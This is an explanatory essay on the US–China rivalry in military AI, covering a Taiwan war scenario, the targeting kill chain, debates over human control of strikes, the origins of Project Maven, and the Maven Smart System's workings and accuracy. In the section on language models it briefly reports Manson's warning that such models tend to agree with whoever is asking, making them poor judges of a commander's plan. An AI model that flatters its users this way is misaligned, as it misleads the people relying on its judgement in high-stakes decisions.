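# The US–China rivalry in military artificial intelligence and the American response

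## What are the two militaries competing over?

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces. They use it, or plan to use it, to identify ships and vehicles in satellite pictures, advise commanders, steer drones, and read and draft documents. American planners have in mind a war over Taiwan, and the geography of that war explains much of what each side wants from the technology. Since the mid-2010s, American defence officials have argued that the United States must move faster because of China's progress.

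China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Chinese Communist Party, which commands them through the Central Military Commission, a small body chaired by the Party's leader, Xi Jinping. One of the PLA's regional headquarters, the Eastern Theater Command, would run a campaign against Taiwan. In the United States, the Pentagon (legally the Department of Defense, and since 2025 also known as the Department of War) sets policy, while the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services under it train people and buy equipment. US Indo-Pacific Command, a headquarters in Hawaii that directs American forces from the US west coast to India, would be responsible for the fighting. So the officials who buy military software are often not the ones who would use it in a war.

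### Why Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing regards it as Chinese territory and will not rule out taking it by force. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, describes three ways the PLA might try: an amphibious invasion, bombardment by missiles and aircraft, or a blockade. It also concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027.

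The 2027 date is a deadline for having a capability, and the Pentagon did not report a decision to attack. Beijing has never published what the 2027 goal requires. In public, it talks of speeding up "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". The last is the PLA's term for building AI into sensing, command and weapons. Chinese officials maintain that peaceful unification is their basic policy. The Department of Defense gives more weight to the absence of the phrase "peaceful unification" from several recent high-level statements, and to what the PLA does around Taiwan. About 2,771 Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone (a buffer of monitored airspace beyond its borders) in 2024, up from 972 in 2021.

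Taiwan sits in the middle of the First Island Chain, the line of islands running from Japan towards the Malay Peninsula that encloses China's coastal seas, and its factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips. American law commits the United States to helping the island defend itself but leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan, and no treaty obliges it to do so. Admiral Samuel Paparo, as head of Indo-Pacific Command, told senators that a Chinese attempt to seize the island would shrink Asia's economic output by 25 per cent and America's by 10 to 12 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner's *US Pacific commander details stark consequences of war with China over Taiwan*. These are one commander's estimates, given to the legislators who vote on the defence budget, and they are best read as a guide to how high the Pentagon thinks the stakes are.

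The US National Defense Strategy of January 2026 ranks China second, behind defence of the homeland and the Western Hemisphere, and never mentions Taiwan by name, according to *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, an analysis by Bonny Lin and Brian Hart of CSIS, a Washington think tank. The 2022 strategy ranked competition with China first. The new one still calls for a defence by denial along the First Island Chain, meaning forces able to make an attack fail rather than punish it afterwards. Lin and Hart read that as covering the Taiwan Strait. The Pentagon judges that the PLA treats a Taiwan war with American intervention as the hardest case it must plan for.

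### Distance, ships and satellites

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so China would fight from its own ports, airfields and missile bases. The nearest large American bases are on the Japanese island of Okinawa, some 600 kilometres from Taiwan. Guam is about 2,700 kilometres away, and Hawaii is more than 8,000, which is roughly nine days' sailing at 20 knots. The bases within useful range of Taiwan are also within range of Chinese missiles. The Department of Defense judges that PLA strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (2,800 to 3,700 kilometres) from the mainland, a range that includes Guam.

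American aircraft operating over such distances have to refuel in the air. Paparo's written statement to Congress, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (April 2026), reported that the tanker fleet did not meet his requirements. Some of his forces were then in the Middle East for the war with Iran. China does not have comparable commitments worldwide, but its advantage shrinks as its ships move farther out to sea. The Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025) lists among the Chinese navy's weaknesses its few overseas bases, its limited capacity to resupply warships far from home, and long-range targeting, to which AI is directly relevant.

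The same researchers repeat a Pentagon count of more than 370 ships in China's navy and a forecast of 435 by 2030. The US Navy had 293 on 1 October 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans* (2026), and its plans from the previous year showed almost no growth by the end of the decade. These often-quoted totals are misleading because the United States has many more aircraft carriers, nuclear-powered submarines, cruisers and destroyers, while China's lead rests heavily on smaller vessels such as frigates and corvettes. A count that excludes support ships gives China 234 warships and the United States 219. The trend is harder to dismiss, because American shipyards are running late and short of capacity, and a Washington consultancy now estimates that China spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, as reported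 in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The Pentagon cannot quickly build more destroyers, which makes cheap drones and better software appealing.

Satellites matter to both sides because the ocean is large and the curve of the earth hides ships from most radars. American forces far from home rely on them for communication, navigation and finding targets, and China increasingly does too. A Department of Defense document credits China with more than 500 satellites able to collect intelligence, but it also gives a figure of more than 359 for January 2024 and only 67 launches that year, so the total is approximate. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007 and has since deployed jammers and ground-based lasers that can disrupt others. Each side would have strong reasons to disable the other's satellites early in a war.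 A drone that needs a constant radio link to its pilot is useless once an enemy jams the link, which is one of the main military arguments for letting machines act on their own.

### Four uses of AI

"Military AI" covers at least four different things, and claims about one often do not carry over to another.

The oldest use of AI in current military programmes is recognising objects in sensor data. Engineers train a model on many labelled examples, such as pictures of ships, until it can mark similar objects in new pictures and give each a confidence score. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, started with recognising objects in drone video. Such a model can miss a ship or mistake a rock for one, and its error rate tends to rise when weather, camouflage or a new type of vessel makes the pictures unlike those it was trained on.

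A decision support system takes such detections, adds other information and recommends actions to a human who decides. The recommendations may concern supplies as well as targets. One of the first prototypes that Paparo named was a tool for decisions about sustainment, which means keeping forces fuelled, armed and repaired. The best-known American decision support system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir.

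Autonomy means that a drone or weapon carries out part of its task without instructions from an operator. Most of it concerns movement, as when an aircraft flies itself home after losing its radio link. That ability alone does not make the aircraft an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest of these technologies. Militaries want to use them to summarise intelligence, translate, answer questions across large archives and draft plans. They can handle text that older software could not, but they can also produce fluent, false answers, which is a problem in an intelligence summary. A single product may combine these technologies, with a language model that lets an officer type questions to a decision support system that uses object recognition.

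### A kill chain, step by step

Officers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to checking the result of a strike. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out the American version in six steps. Suppose American forces are hunting a Chinese destroyer in the Philippine Sea, east of Taiwan.

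Each military must first find the other's ships. Satellites and patrol aircraft collect far more images than analysts can look at. Analysts used to search them one by one, so many were seen late or never. Recognition software can scan all of them and mark probable ships for analysts to check.

A bright shape on the water might be a destroyer, a tanker or a ferry. To identify it, analysts measured its length, compared its outline with reference photographs, checked whether its radar signals matched a known type, and looked for the identification signal that merchant ships broadcast. Software can make these comparisons together and rank the possibilities. Combining data from different sensors, which engineers call data fusion, is difficult because the sensors report at different times and with different errors.

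Tracking is the next step, and delay does the most harm here. A destroyer at 30 knots covers about 56 kilometres in an hour, so an hour after a satellite has passed, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 10,000 square kilometres. After two hours the circle is four times as large, which is bigger than Taiwan. Watch officers traditionally plotted each sighting, estimated course and speed, and asked for another look. AI tools are supposed to link new sightings to old ones automatically, predict where the ship will be and suggest which sensor to point there.

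The next step is to match the target to a weapon. Staff officers did this by telephone, chat and spreadsheet, working out which aircraft, submarines or missile batteries were close enough, what they had left to fire, whether friendly or neutral ships were in the way, and whether the rules of engagement allowed the attack. Decision support software can gather the options in one place, with an estimated time for each, and the commander chooses among them.

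AI saves little time in the strike itself. A crew loads the target's position and launches on the commander's order, and a subsonic cruise missile fired from 900 kilometres away still takes about an hour to arrive. The hope is instead that AI will make the strike more accurate. In the last minutes the missile relies on its own seeker, and better target recognition might help it tell the destroyer from a decoy or a passing freighter.

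Finally, analysts compare images from before and after a strike to judge the damage. Until they finish, a commander may waste missiles on a sinking ship or leave a working one alone. Software that flags changes between two images could shorten the wait.

The PLA would go through the same steps against an American aircraft carrier. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 public PLA requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024 and found that most of those about targeting concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. That fits the PLA Navy's known weakness in long-range targeting. For either side, the weakest step limits the whole process. Matching targets to weapons quickly achieves little when the missiles have run out, and Paparo complained to Congress that munitions production matched neither the rate of use nor the threat.

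### Who decides to fire

Public debate about military AI is often about whether a human is "in the loop". In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each strike. For example, software may find a destroyer and propose a missile strike, but an officer must approve that attack before the missile is fired.

Under human supervision, often called "on the loop", the machine attacks unless someone stops it. Navies have accepted this for close defence for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow to approve each engagement. Paparo makes a similar argument for using AI to defend against hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and manoeuvre in flight.

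A weapon that selects its own target attacks without human approval or supervision. Commanders might send one into an area of sea, set to attack any ship of a certain class, and nobody would confirm the particular ship before the attack. Even this idea predates modern AI. In the 1980s the United States had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could have attacked Soviet ships without direct human control.

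Real systems blur these distinctions. An officer may choose the destroyer as the target while the missile's seeker selects which of several nearby ships to hit. Approval can also become a formality, because a person with twenty seconds to judge a recommendation from software that has been right all week will probably accept it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and it makes a rule requiring human approval a weaker safeguard than it seems. A Pentagon directive last updated in January 2023 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation.

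### The argument for speed

The American case for rapid adoption of AI starts from this picture of a long-range war, in which the side that sees and decides first can strike first. Paparo wrote that his forces must observe, decide, act and learn faster than the adversary, and he listed AI among the means. The PLA's requests typically involve small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues argue that this quick experimentation should push American leaders to reform how the Pentagon buys technology and to speed up responsible adoption of AI.

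The claim that China's progress obliges the United States to adopt military AI quickly depends on several assumptions that could be false. The first is that the PLA is fielding AI that works, and a request to a supplier is poor evidence of that. The second is that faster decisions would change the outcome of a war that may depend more on missiles, fuel and ships. The third is that adopting the same technology is a better response than disrupting China's. Probasco and colleagues themselves recommend spending on deception and on ways to defeat Chinese sensors, which would make Chinese AI less effective without copying it. The fourth is that falling behind is more dangerous than moving hastily, which could lead to mistaken strikes or to a crisis that moves too fast for either government to stop.

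## Did concern about China create Project Maven?

Rivalry with China and Russia explains why a senior Pentagon official was looking for an AI project, but a backlog of drone video much better explains the form that Project Maven took. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who founded Maven in April 2017, had worried about Chinese military technology for years and hoped that AI would restore America's lead. Although the project has a reputation as the Pentagon's answer to China, his founding memo does not mention the country. The first task he set was to help analysts get through drone video from the war against ISIS, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria.

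### The Third Offset

Work is a retired Marine artillery colonel who spent most of the 2000s at a Washington think tank. According to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), the think tank had helped design war games in the late 1990s against a "large peer competitor" modelled on a rising China, and Work familiarised himself with them. In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley, a former White House strategist, published a report arguing that other countries were catching up in guided weapons and that unmanned and autonomous systems would dominate the next era of war. Four months later Work became the Pentagon's second-ranking official.

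Work called his programme the Third Offset because he saw it as the third time the United States had used technology to offset an opponent's strengths. In a speech of January 2015, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, he traced the first offset to the 1950s, when President Eisenhower reckoned that the West would need 92 divisions to check 175 Soviet ones in Europe. Neither the United States nor its recovering allies could afford that, so Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons, in which America had a large lead. The Soviet Union then built up its own arsenal, and by the 1970s the American nuclear threat was no longer credible. The second offset consisted of precision weapons, with sensors to aim them at Soviet forces far behind the front. Work said the Soviets watched an American demonstration in 1982 and concluded within two years that such weapons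 could do the job of small nuclear ones.

American forces had precision weapons almost to themselves for about 25 years. By 2014, China and Russia had accurate long-range missiles that could keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. Work expected AI and autonomy to give American forces their next advantage. Software would help commanders understand a battle and decide faster than their opponents, and autonomous craft would let American forces spread out and reach farther.

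This history was partly salesmanship. Gentile and colleagues point out that nobody in Eisenhower's day spoke of a First Offset, and that no Soviet invasion ever tested either offset. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who worked with Robert Work, told them that the "myth" helped him give people permission to think differently. Worry about China and Russia also left many possible projects open, and the Third Offset did not always mean AI. Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary who announced it in November 2014, did not single out any technology, and Work's own list of investments two months later ranged from undersea drones to railguns.

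### What Work said about China

In his speeches Work nearly always paired China with Russia. He opened the January 2015 speech with three surprises of the previous year: Russia's seizure of Crimea, the ISIS offensive in Iraq and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. He criticised China's conduct in the East and South China Seas, and noted that its defence budget had grown by double digits nearly every year for a decade. He also said a Pentagon review had found a key gap in American intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The Pentagon planned to buy more of these capabilities, which would give analysts still more pictures to go through.

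Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, made a much fuller case for AI that December. He judged that China probably posed a more enduring challenge than Russia and said it was "investing heavily in robotics and autonomy", without naming a programme or a sum. In the same sentence he cited Russia, whose chief of the general staff had predicted fully robotic units. Most of his battlefield examples also involved Russia. In eastern Ukraine, commanders who used the radio had come under concentrated artillery fire within minutes. One of the first uses he proposed for machine learning was spotting early signs of an operation like the one in Crimea, where Russian soldiers had appeared without insignia.

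Work had reason to be careful about China in public. Gentile and colleagues report that he and others complained that President Obama's White House, throughout its time in office, rejected any wording that cast China as a potential adversary. The speeches may therefore understate his concern. That constraint does not explain the wording of the Maven memo, because he issued it under President Trump, whose administration was more willing to treat China as a competitor.

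In October 2016 the leaders of the Third Offset said they had hardly begun with AI. Work spoke of "modest investments", and General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military was "barely scratching the surface" (USNI News, 2016). By the end of that year Work was also promoting deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, for a purpose that had nothing to do with China. He was "absolutely certain" that it would help the United States understand ISIS as a network, according to CHIPS, a US Navy technology magazine.

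The following February, the New York Times reported that Work had expected to find "the smartest guys in AI" inside his own department but learned that they were at Facebook and Google. The reporters added that such people were increasingly in China as well, according to a summary in Electronic Design's *China looks to compete with U.S. on artificial intelligence* (2017). Two months before the memo, the gap that had surprised Work was between the Pentagon and American companies.

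### The Breakfast Club and Colonel Cukor

Two groups spread Work's ideas through the Pentagon. A panel of senior officers and officials met every quarter. Beneath it, a working group called the Breakfast Club met twice a month on Wednesday mornings. Its members were mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and civilians of similar rank who had access to their chiefs. They prepared the panel's meetings, exchanged ideas and checked drafts of Work's speeches. Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, told Gentile and colleagues that about a third of them believed in the Third Offset at the start, a third came because they were ordered to, and the rest were sceptics who wanted to learn more. Selva recalled that seeing what ISIS was achieving with cheap drones helped win over doubters on the senior panel.

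Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, attended the Breakfast Club and became Maven's first chief. A few months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, he was in Afghanistan, tracking al-Qaeda targets with spreadsheets and PowerPoint diagrams that were not much help, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven. In 2011 he helped bring Palantir's data software to the same war. By combining records from different sources, the software showed at one point that American forces had raided a single location at least 20 times.

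*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began looking for an AI project in 2016. Cukor proposed object recognition in drone video. Work liked the idea and asked for a demonstration, so one of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This impressed Work, who approved the project in April 2017.

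In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson traces Cukor's motives largely to the wars he had seen. He wanted to bring intelligence directly into combat operations, bypass a bureaucracy that he thought had failed the troops, and reduce the mistakes in which American forces killed civilians, allies and each other. China appears in her account of his aims as a rival market. He wanted defence spending to tie young American AI companies to the United States so that they would not seek customers in China. Manson does not date this aim, so it is weak evidence of his motives when Project Maven was founded.

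Maven was one of three demonstration projects that Work placed under the senior panel. Another used AI to help analysts search satellite images, as part of an effort against North Korea's long-range missiles. The third was a centre where the military and the intelligence agencies would share information about space and manage satellites under threat of attack. Only the space centre had an obvious use in a war with China or Russia.

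### The memo of 26 April 2017

Work founded the project with a short Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He began by saying that the Pentagon needed to use AI more effectively "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and added that it had to "do much more, and move much faster". The only opponent he named was ISIS. The team's first task was to automate part of the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones, "in support of the Defeat-ISIS campaign". Work expected this to reduce analysts' workload and produce more intelligence that troops could act on.

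"Competitors" would be an odd word for a jihadist group. Work's circle had spent three years promoting the term for China and Russia, and the opening sentence reads most naturally as a reference to them. The word could also cover Iran and North Korea, which Work said in 2015 were included in the Third Offset.

Most of the memo is about organisation. Work told the team to label data, develop or buy algorithms, find computing power and add the results to existing programmes in 90-day sprints. He wanted monthly reports. He also put the team in charge of all existing AI initiatives in defence intelligence, and told it to move on to other intelligence missions once it had succeeded with drone video. The war against ISIS alone did not require so wide a mandate. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, later described the project as a spark that would spread AI through the rest of the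 department.

The memo does not mention China, but that is only weak evidence that China was not a motive. An order to set up an office need not list the country's rivals, and Maven's founders were guarded about their aims. Manson found that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI for targeting, yet for several years even internal discussions avoided the word. They could have kept quiet about China too, but they had less reason to. Talk of targeting might have ended the project, whereas by 2017 rivalry with China was probably an argument in its favour.

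That July Cukor told a conference, "We are in an AI arms race." According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he then explained that the race was happening in industry, among the five big internet companies. China does not come up in that account. Cukor talked about 38 classes of objects that the software should detect, especially in the fight against ISIS, and about his hope that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three.

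### Was the Middle East only a testing ground?

Manson believes the Pentagon created Project Maven because of China, even though the work started in the Middle East. She told Bateman that the Pentagon wanted to prepare for a possible conflict with China, its greatest worry. She told The Wire China that the team began in the Middle East because American drones flying over active combat there supplied the data, and because good software might save lives there. The dates support her view, since Work published his argument for robotic warfare five months before ISIS captured Mosul and cannot have got the idea from the war against ISIS.

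Much of her evidence, though, is what the founders told her, and Cukor first met her in 2024, by which time rivalry with China had long been a standard justification for military AI. The RAND interviews, most of them from 2019, have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Former officials may remember their reasons accurately, but this account also flatters them, because it credits them with foreseeing the Pentagon's main concern of the following decade. Russia is also almost absent from the story now, although it took up at least as much of Work's speeches as China did.

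The rival explanation is that the Pentagon created Maven because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of the data from one drone. Nobody looked at most of it, even though the Pentagon had been hiring analysts as fast as it could for years. In AIwire's *Algorithms at War* (2017), Shanahan also justified Maven by pointing to analysts who spent hours a day in front of screens. Both statements date from the project's first year, and the problem they describe would have existed without any Chinese threat. C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, concluded in 2018 that Maven was "specifically sold and built" for fighting a violent non-state group.

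Allen also reported that AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and where occasional failures would not be disastrous. Drone video fit that advice regardless of whether the Pentagon's larger concern was China or overworked analysts.

Manson found that the Maven team had "enormous difficulty" persuading Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would fight China, to use AI, and the command adopted the Maven Smart System only after years of resistance. She allows that existing contractors and programmes may partly explain this, since other systems also promised to bring all the data together in one place. Still, Greg Grant, a former aide to Work, recalled that around 2014 the command was warning that it lacked the basic tools for a war with China. Its resistance to Maven is good evidence that the demand for the project did not come from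 the Pacific, but little can be inferred from it about what Work and Cukor had in mind.

The data the team collected is a better guide to its early priorities. The team began its big effort to gather pictures of Chinese vessels only in 2023, six years after the memo, which suggests that a war with China was not the project's immediate purpose.

Concern about China most likely played a real but limited part in creating Project Maven. Cukor's idea might have remained a small attempt to ease the analysts' load without the Third Offset, because Work's search for an AI showcase brought it money, speed and direct access to the Pentagon's leaders. Work would still have wanted a showcase if there had been no backlog of video, but he might well have picked a different one. Concern about China and Russia strongly motivated Work as Maven's sponsor but had little effect on what the team built in its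 first years. No published document settles whether Work would have approved the project if ISIS had been the only reason for it.

### China's AI plan came afterwards

In July 2017 the Chinese government released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. The plan cannot have prompted Work's memo, which he had issued in April. But American officials already knew something of Chinese research by then, as Work's 2015 speech shows.

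Concern about China did add to the urgency in Washington. It increasingly influenced calls for an American AI strategy, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The Trump administration launched its American AI Initiative in February 2019. The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy had already put competition between states ahead of terrorism, and that summer an Air Force general defending Maven spoke of competing with "world-class peer competitors".

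Work's emphasis shifted after he left office in July 2017. That November he spoke of a new "Sputnik moment" (Cohen, 2017, *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*). A report he produced with the data company Govini warned that the American military could lead the coming revolution "or fall victim to it" (O'Connor, 2017, *U.S. Is Losing to Russia and China in War for Artificial Intelligence*). Both warnings still paired China with Russia. By June 2018, he was describing a distinct Chinese strategy of using espionage to develop weapons faster, breaking up the systems on which American forces depend, and attacking first (Defense & Aerospace Report, 2018, *CNAS’ Work on China’s Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages*). He may have become more candid rather than more worried, since former officials can speak more freely than serving ones.

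The Hoover essay suggests that the first American steps towards a national AI strategy also made Beijing more afraid of falling behind. Kania (2020), a specialist on the PLA, found that this fear helped to motivate China's military AI projects, and that Chinese writers often call the American military the "powerful adversary". In a defence white paper of July 2019, the Chinese government warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap". Like Work's speeches, the white paper also argued for military modernisation, and Chinese officials had as much reason as American ones to say their rival was ahead.

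## How does Maven work, and how well would it work against China?

People use the name Maven for two things. One is a set of recognition models that mark tanks, ships and people in images. The other is the Maven Smart System, a platform that puts those marks on a map with many other kinds of data and helps officers choose a weapon. The platform appears to help American staffs handle more targets with fewer people. The recognition models have a weaker record, and they did worst when the military moved them to a new place. In a war with China, both would have to work at sea, against targets they have never been used on in combat, over communications links that the PLA would be trying to cut.

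### Teaching a model to recognise a tank

To train the model, people first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of pictures and label them. The model is a long series of calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers run a picture through it, compare its boxes with the human ones, and change the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times over the whole collection. Engineers also choose the confidence score below which the software hides a box. Setting it lower catches more real targets but gives analysts more false alarms.

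A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven. The Pentagon had years of old drone video, but Maven's engineers could not make it work with current systems. Manson told The Wire China that military volunteers did the first labelling, but some scrawled expletives on the images, and the labelling was so inconsistent that the team had to look elsewhere. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US government and now runs part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

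The team's first models, sent to Somalia in 2017, labelled clouds as flying school buses. Kraus reports that special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. After more work it sometimes helped, and during one raid it marked a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had noticed. But in Afghanistan the following year, it misidentified trees as people and rocks as buildings.

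A later test shows why the team persisted. American forces had been about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it marked him in less than a second. A single clip is little evidence of average performance, but no analyst can watch every part of a screen at once for hours.

### From a picture to an order

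At first, troops saw Maven's boxes inside the program they already used to watch drone video. Colonel Cukor wanted a single digital map on which an officer could click on a dot, take its coordinates and aim at it. He had hoped Google would build the map, but Google declined to renew its contract after staff protests in 2018, and Palantir built it instead. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the map for targeting in 2020.

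By 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The sources range from drone video and radar to intercepted signals and written reports. Contractors had built many of the sensors with their own data formats, so analysts went from terminal to terminal and sometimes carried printouts between them. Cukor has estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The platform converts the feeds to a common format, so a photograph of a vehicle and a radio signal from the same spot appear together on the map.

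Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a road. A recognition model draws a box around the launcher and gives it a score. The box appears on the map in yellow, the colour for potential targets. Friendly forces, schools and hospitals appear in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg. An analyst opens the picture, checks the label against other feeds, and accepts or rejects it.

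If the analyst accepts it, the launcher goes into a queue of targets. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, did this with three mouse clicks. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could attack the launcher and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one, orders the strike through the same program, and can then call up new pictures to see the result. Stanley said staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

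A person makes at least two decisions, about what the object is and whether to attack it. Those decisions can be very quick. One officer described agreeing with the software's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The best public evidence that the Maven Smart System saves labour comes from exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using the system could match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Exercises tend to overstate how well software performs, but the saving would be enormous even if these did. CSIS also maintains that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is thin because its figures cover speed and staffing, not how often the faster decisions were right.

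### What language models add

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to classified networks. Claude then supplied the Maven Smart System's language functions. It could answer questions, summarise documents and help officers develop possible courses of action. A former NGA technology chief told Manson that such models can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

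Vision models find the launchers in photographs, and language models speed up the steps that follow, as Manson explained to Bateman. Officers therefore cannot rely on a language model to correct a bad detection. If the vision model has marked forty rocks as launchers, an officer may receive a well-written summary of forty launchers. Manson also warned that language models tend to agree with whoever is asking, which makes them poor judges of a commander's own plan.

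In early 2026 the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over contract terms. Several other companies have since agreed to provide models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would replace Claude in the Maven Smart System.

### Why accuracy collapsed in new places

Published figures on Maven's accuracy come from different years and conditions.

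| Conditions | Reported performance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early models | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, dry and open ground | About 70 per cent success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, green jungle | 30 per cent or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early 2022, before retraining | 10 to 30 per cent | The Wire China |
| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024 | About 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
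| Ukraine, long after the first deployment | Ten false detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The percentages are hard to compare because "accuracy" can mean at least two things. If a picture contains 100 tanks and the software marks 60 of them along with 60 rocks, it has found 60 per cent of the tanks, but half of its marks are wrong. Most published accounts do not specify which measure they use. The last row of the table is easier to interpret, but discouraging. At ten false detections per square kilometre, analysts would have to reject 9,000 wrong marks in an area 30 kilometres on each side.

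Maven's developers began without a measure of how accurate human analysts were, so they could not tell whether the software was better or worse. They also argued that the comparison was unfair, because software can search areas too large for any team of analysts. That is a reasonable argument for using Maven to decide where people should look first, but a poor one for acting on its detections without a check.

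Performance fell in the Philippines because the background was different. A vision model learns the patterns of light and colour that went with a label in its training pictures, including those in the background, rather than the idea of a person or a tank. In desert footage, a dark upright shape on pale ground is usually a person. In the Philippines, people walked in front of thick green jungle, so the contrast the model depended on was gone. Such algorithms are reliable only where conditions resemble those of their training, according to the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy. The confidence score may not reveal the problem, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when a picture is unlike any in its training.

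In Ukraine, snow made vehicles harder for the models to detect because it changed how the ground looked and hid the vehicles' outlines. The models also failed to recognise tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they could not help analysts judge whether a strike had worked.

American forces in Europe set up a targeting cell when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its staff collected satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain their models, sometimes overnight. The team also cut the number of algorithms for use in Ukraine from more than 1,500 to about two dozen. Detection scores began to recover, though Manson does not give the final figures.

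By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing Ukraine "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid the legal meaning of "target". On some days it sent 70, and on the busiest day 267. Ukraine could strike them more easily once it had American rocket launchers with GPS-guided missiles. The Ukrainians were getting a great deal of information, but the counts don't show how many of the points turned out to be real or how many Ukraine hit.

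Retraining worked in Ukraine under favourable conditions. The United States was not itself at war, so its satellites kept taking pictures and its cloud computers, which cost $1 million a month, kept running. The war also lasted long enough for the improved models to matter. If China attacked Taiwan, the United States might not have weeks to wait for poor early detections to improve.

### A thousand targets in a day

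An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it again to 5,000. These figures, which journalists and analysts have widely repeated, are estimates of capacity from one anonymous official at an agency that helps build the system.

The war with Iran in 2026 provides a partial check. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Manson put the total at roughly 6,000 after ten days. By 9 April it had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. The campaign lasted 38 days, according to Stanley in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That averages about 340 targets a day, with about 600 a day in the first ten days and 250 a day after that.

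The opening day's total fits the claim of 1,000, and none of these totals comes near 5,000. The later fall does not disprove the higher figure, since commanders may have had fewer targets left or wanted to save munitions. But the totals from Iran do not establish that language models multiply the number of strikes by five.

Targets processed, targets struck and military results are also easy to confuse. Staff process a target when they identify it and match it to a weapon. Forces strike it when they fire that weapon, even if the target turns out to be a decoy or an empty building. A military result is an effect on the enemy, such as leaving it unable to launch missiles or getting it to agree to terms. The NGA official was describing what the system makes possible, and Central Command counts strikes, so neither figure measures results. Bateman, who used to work at the Pentagon, compared the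 strike totals to the body counts of earlier wars, which officials mistook for progress. Manson made a similar point about Russia, which had badly misjudged Ukraine's will to fight, a mistake that a longer list of targets would not have corrected.

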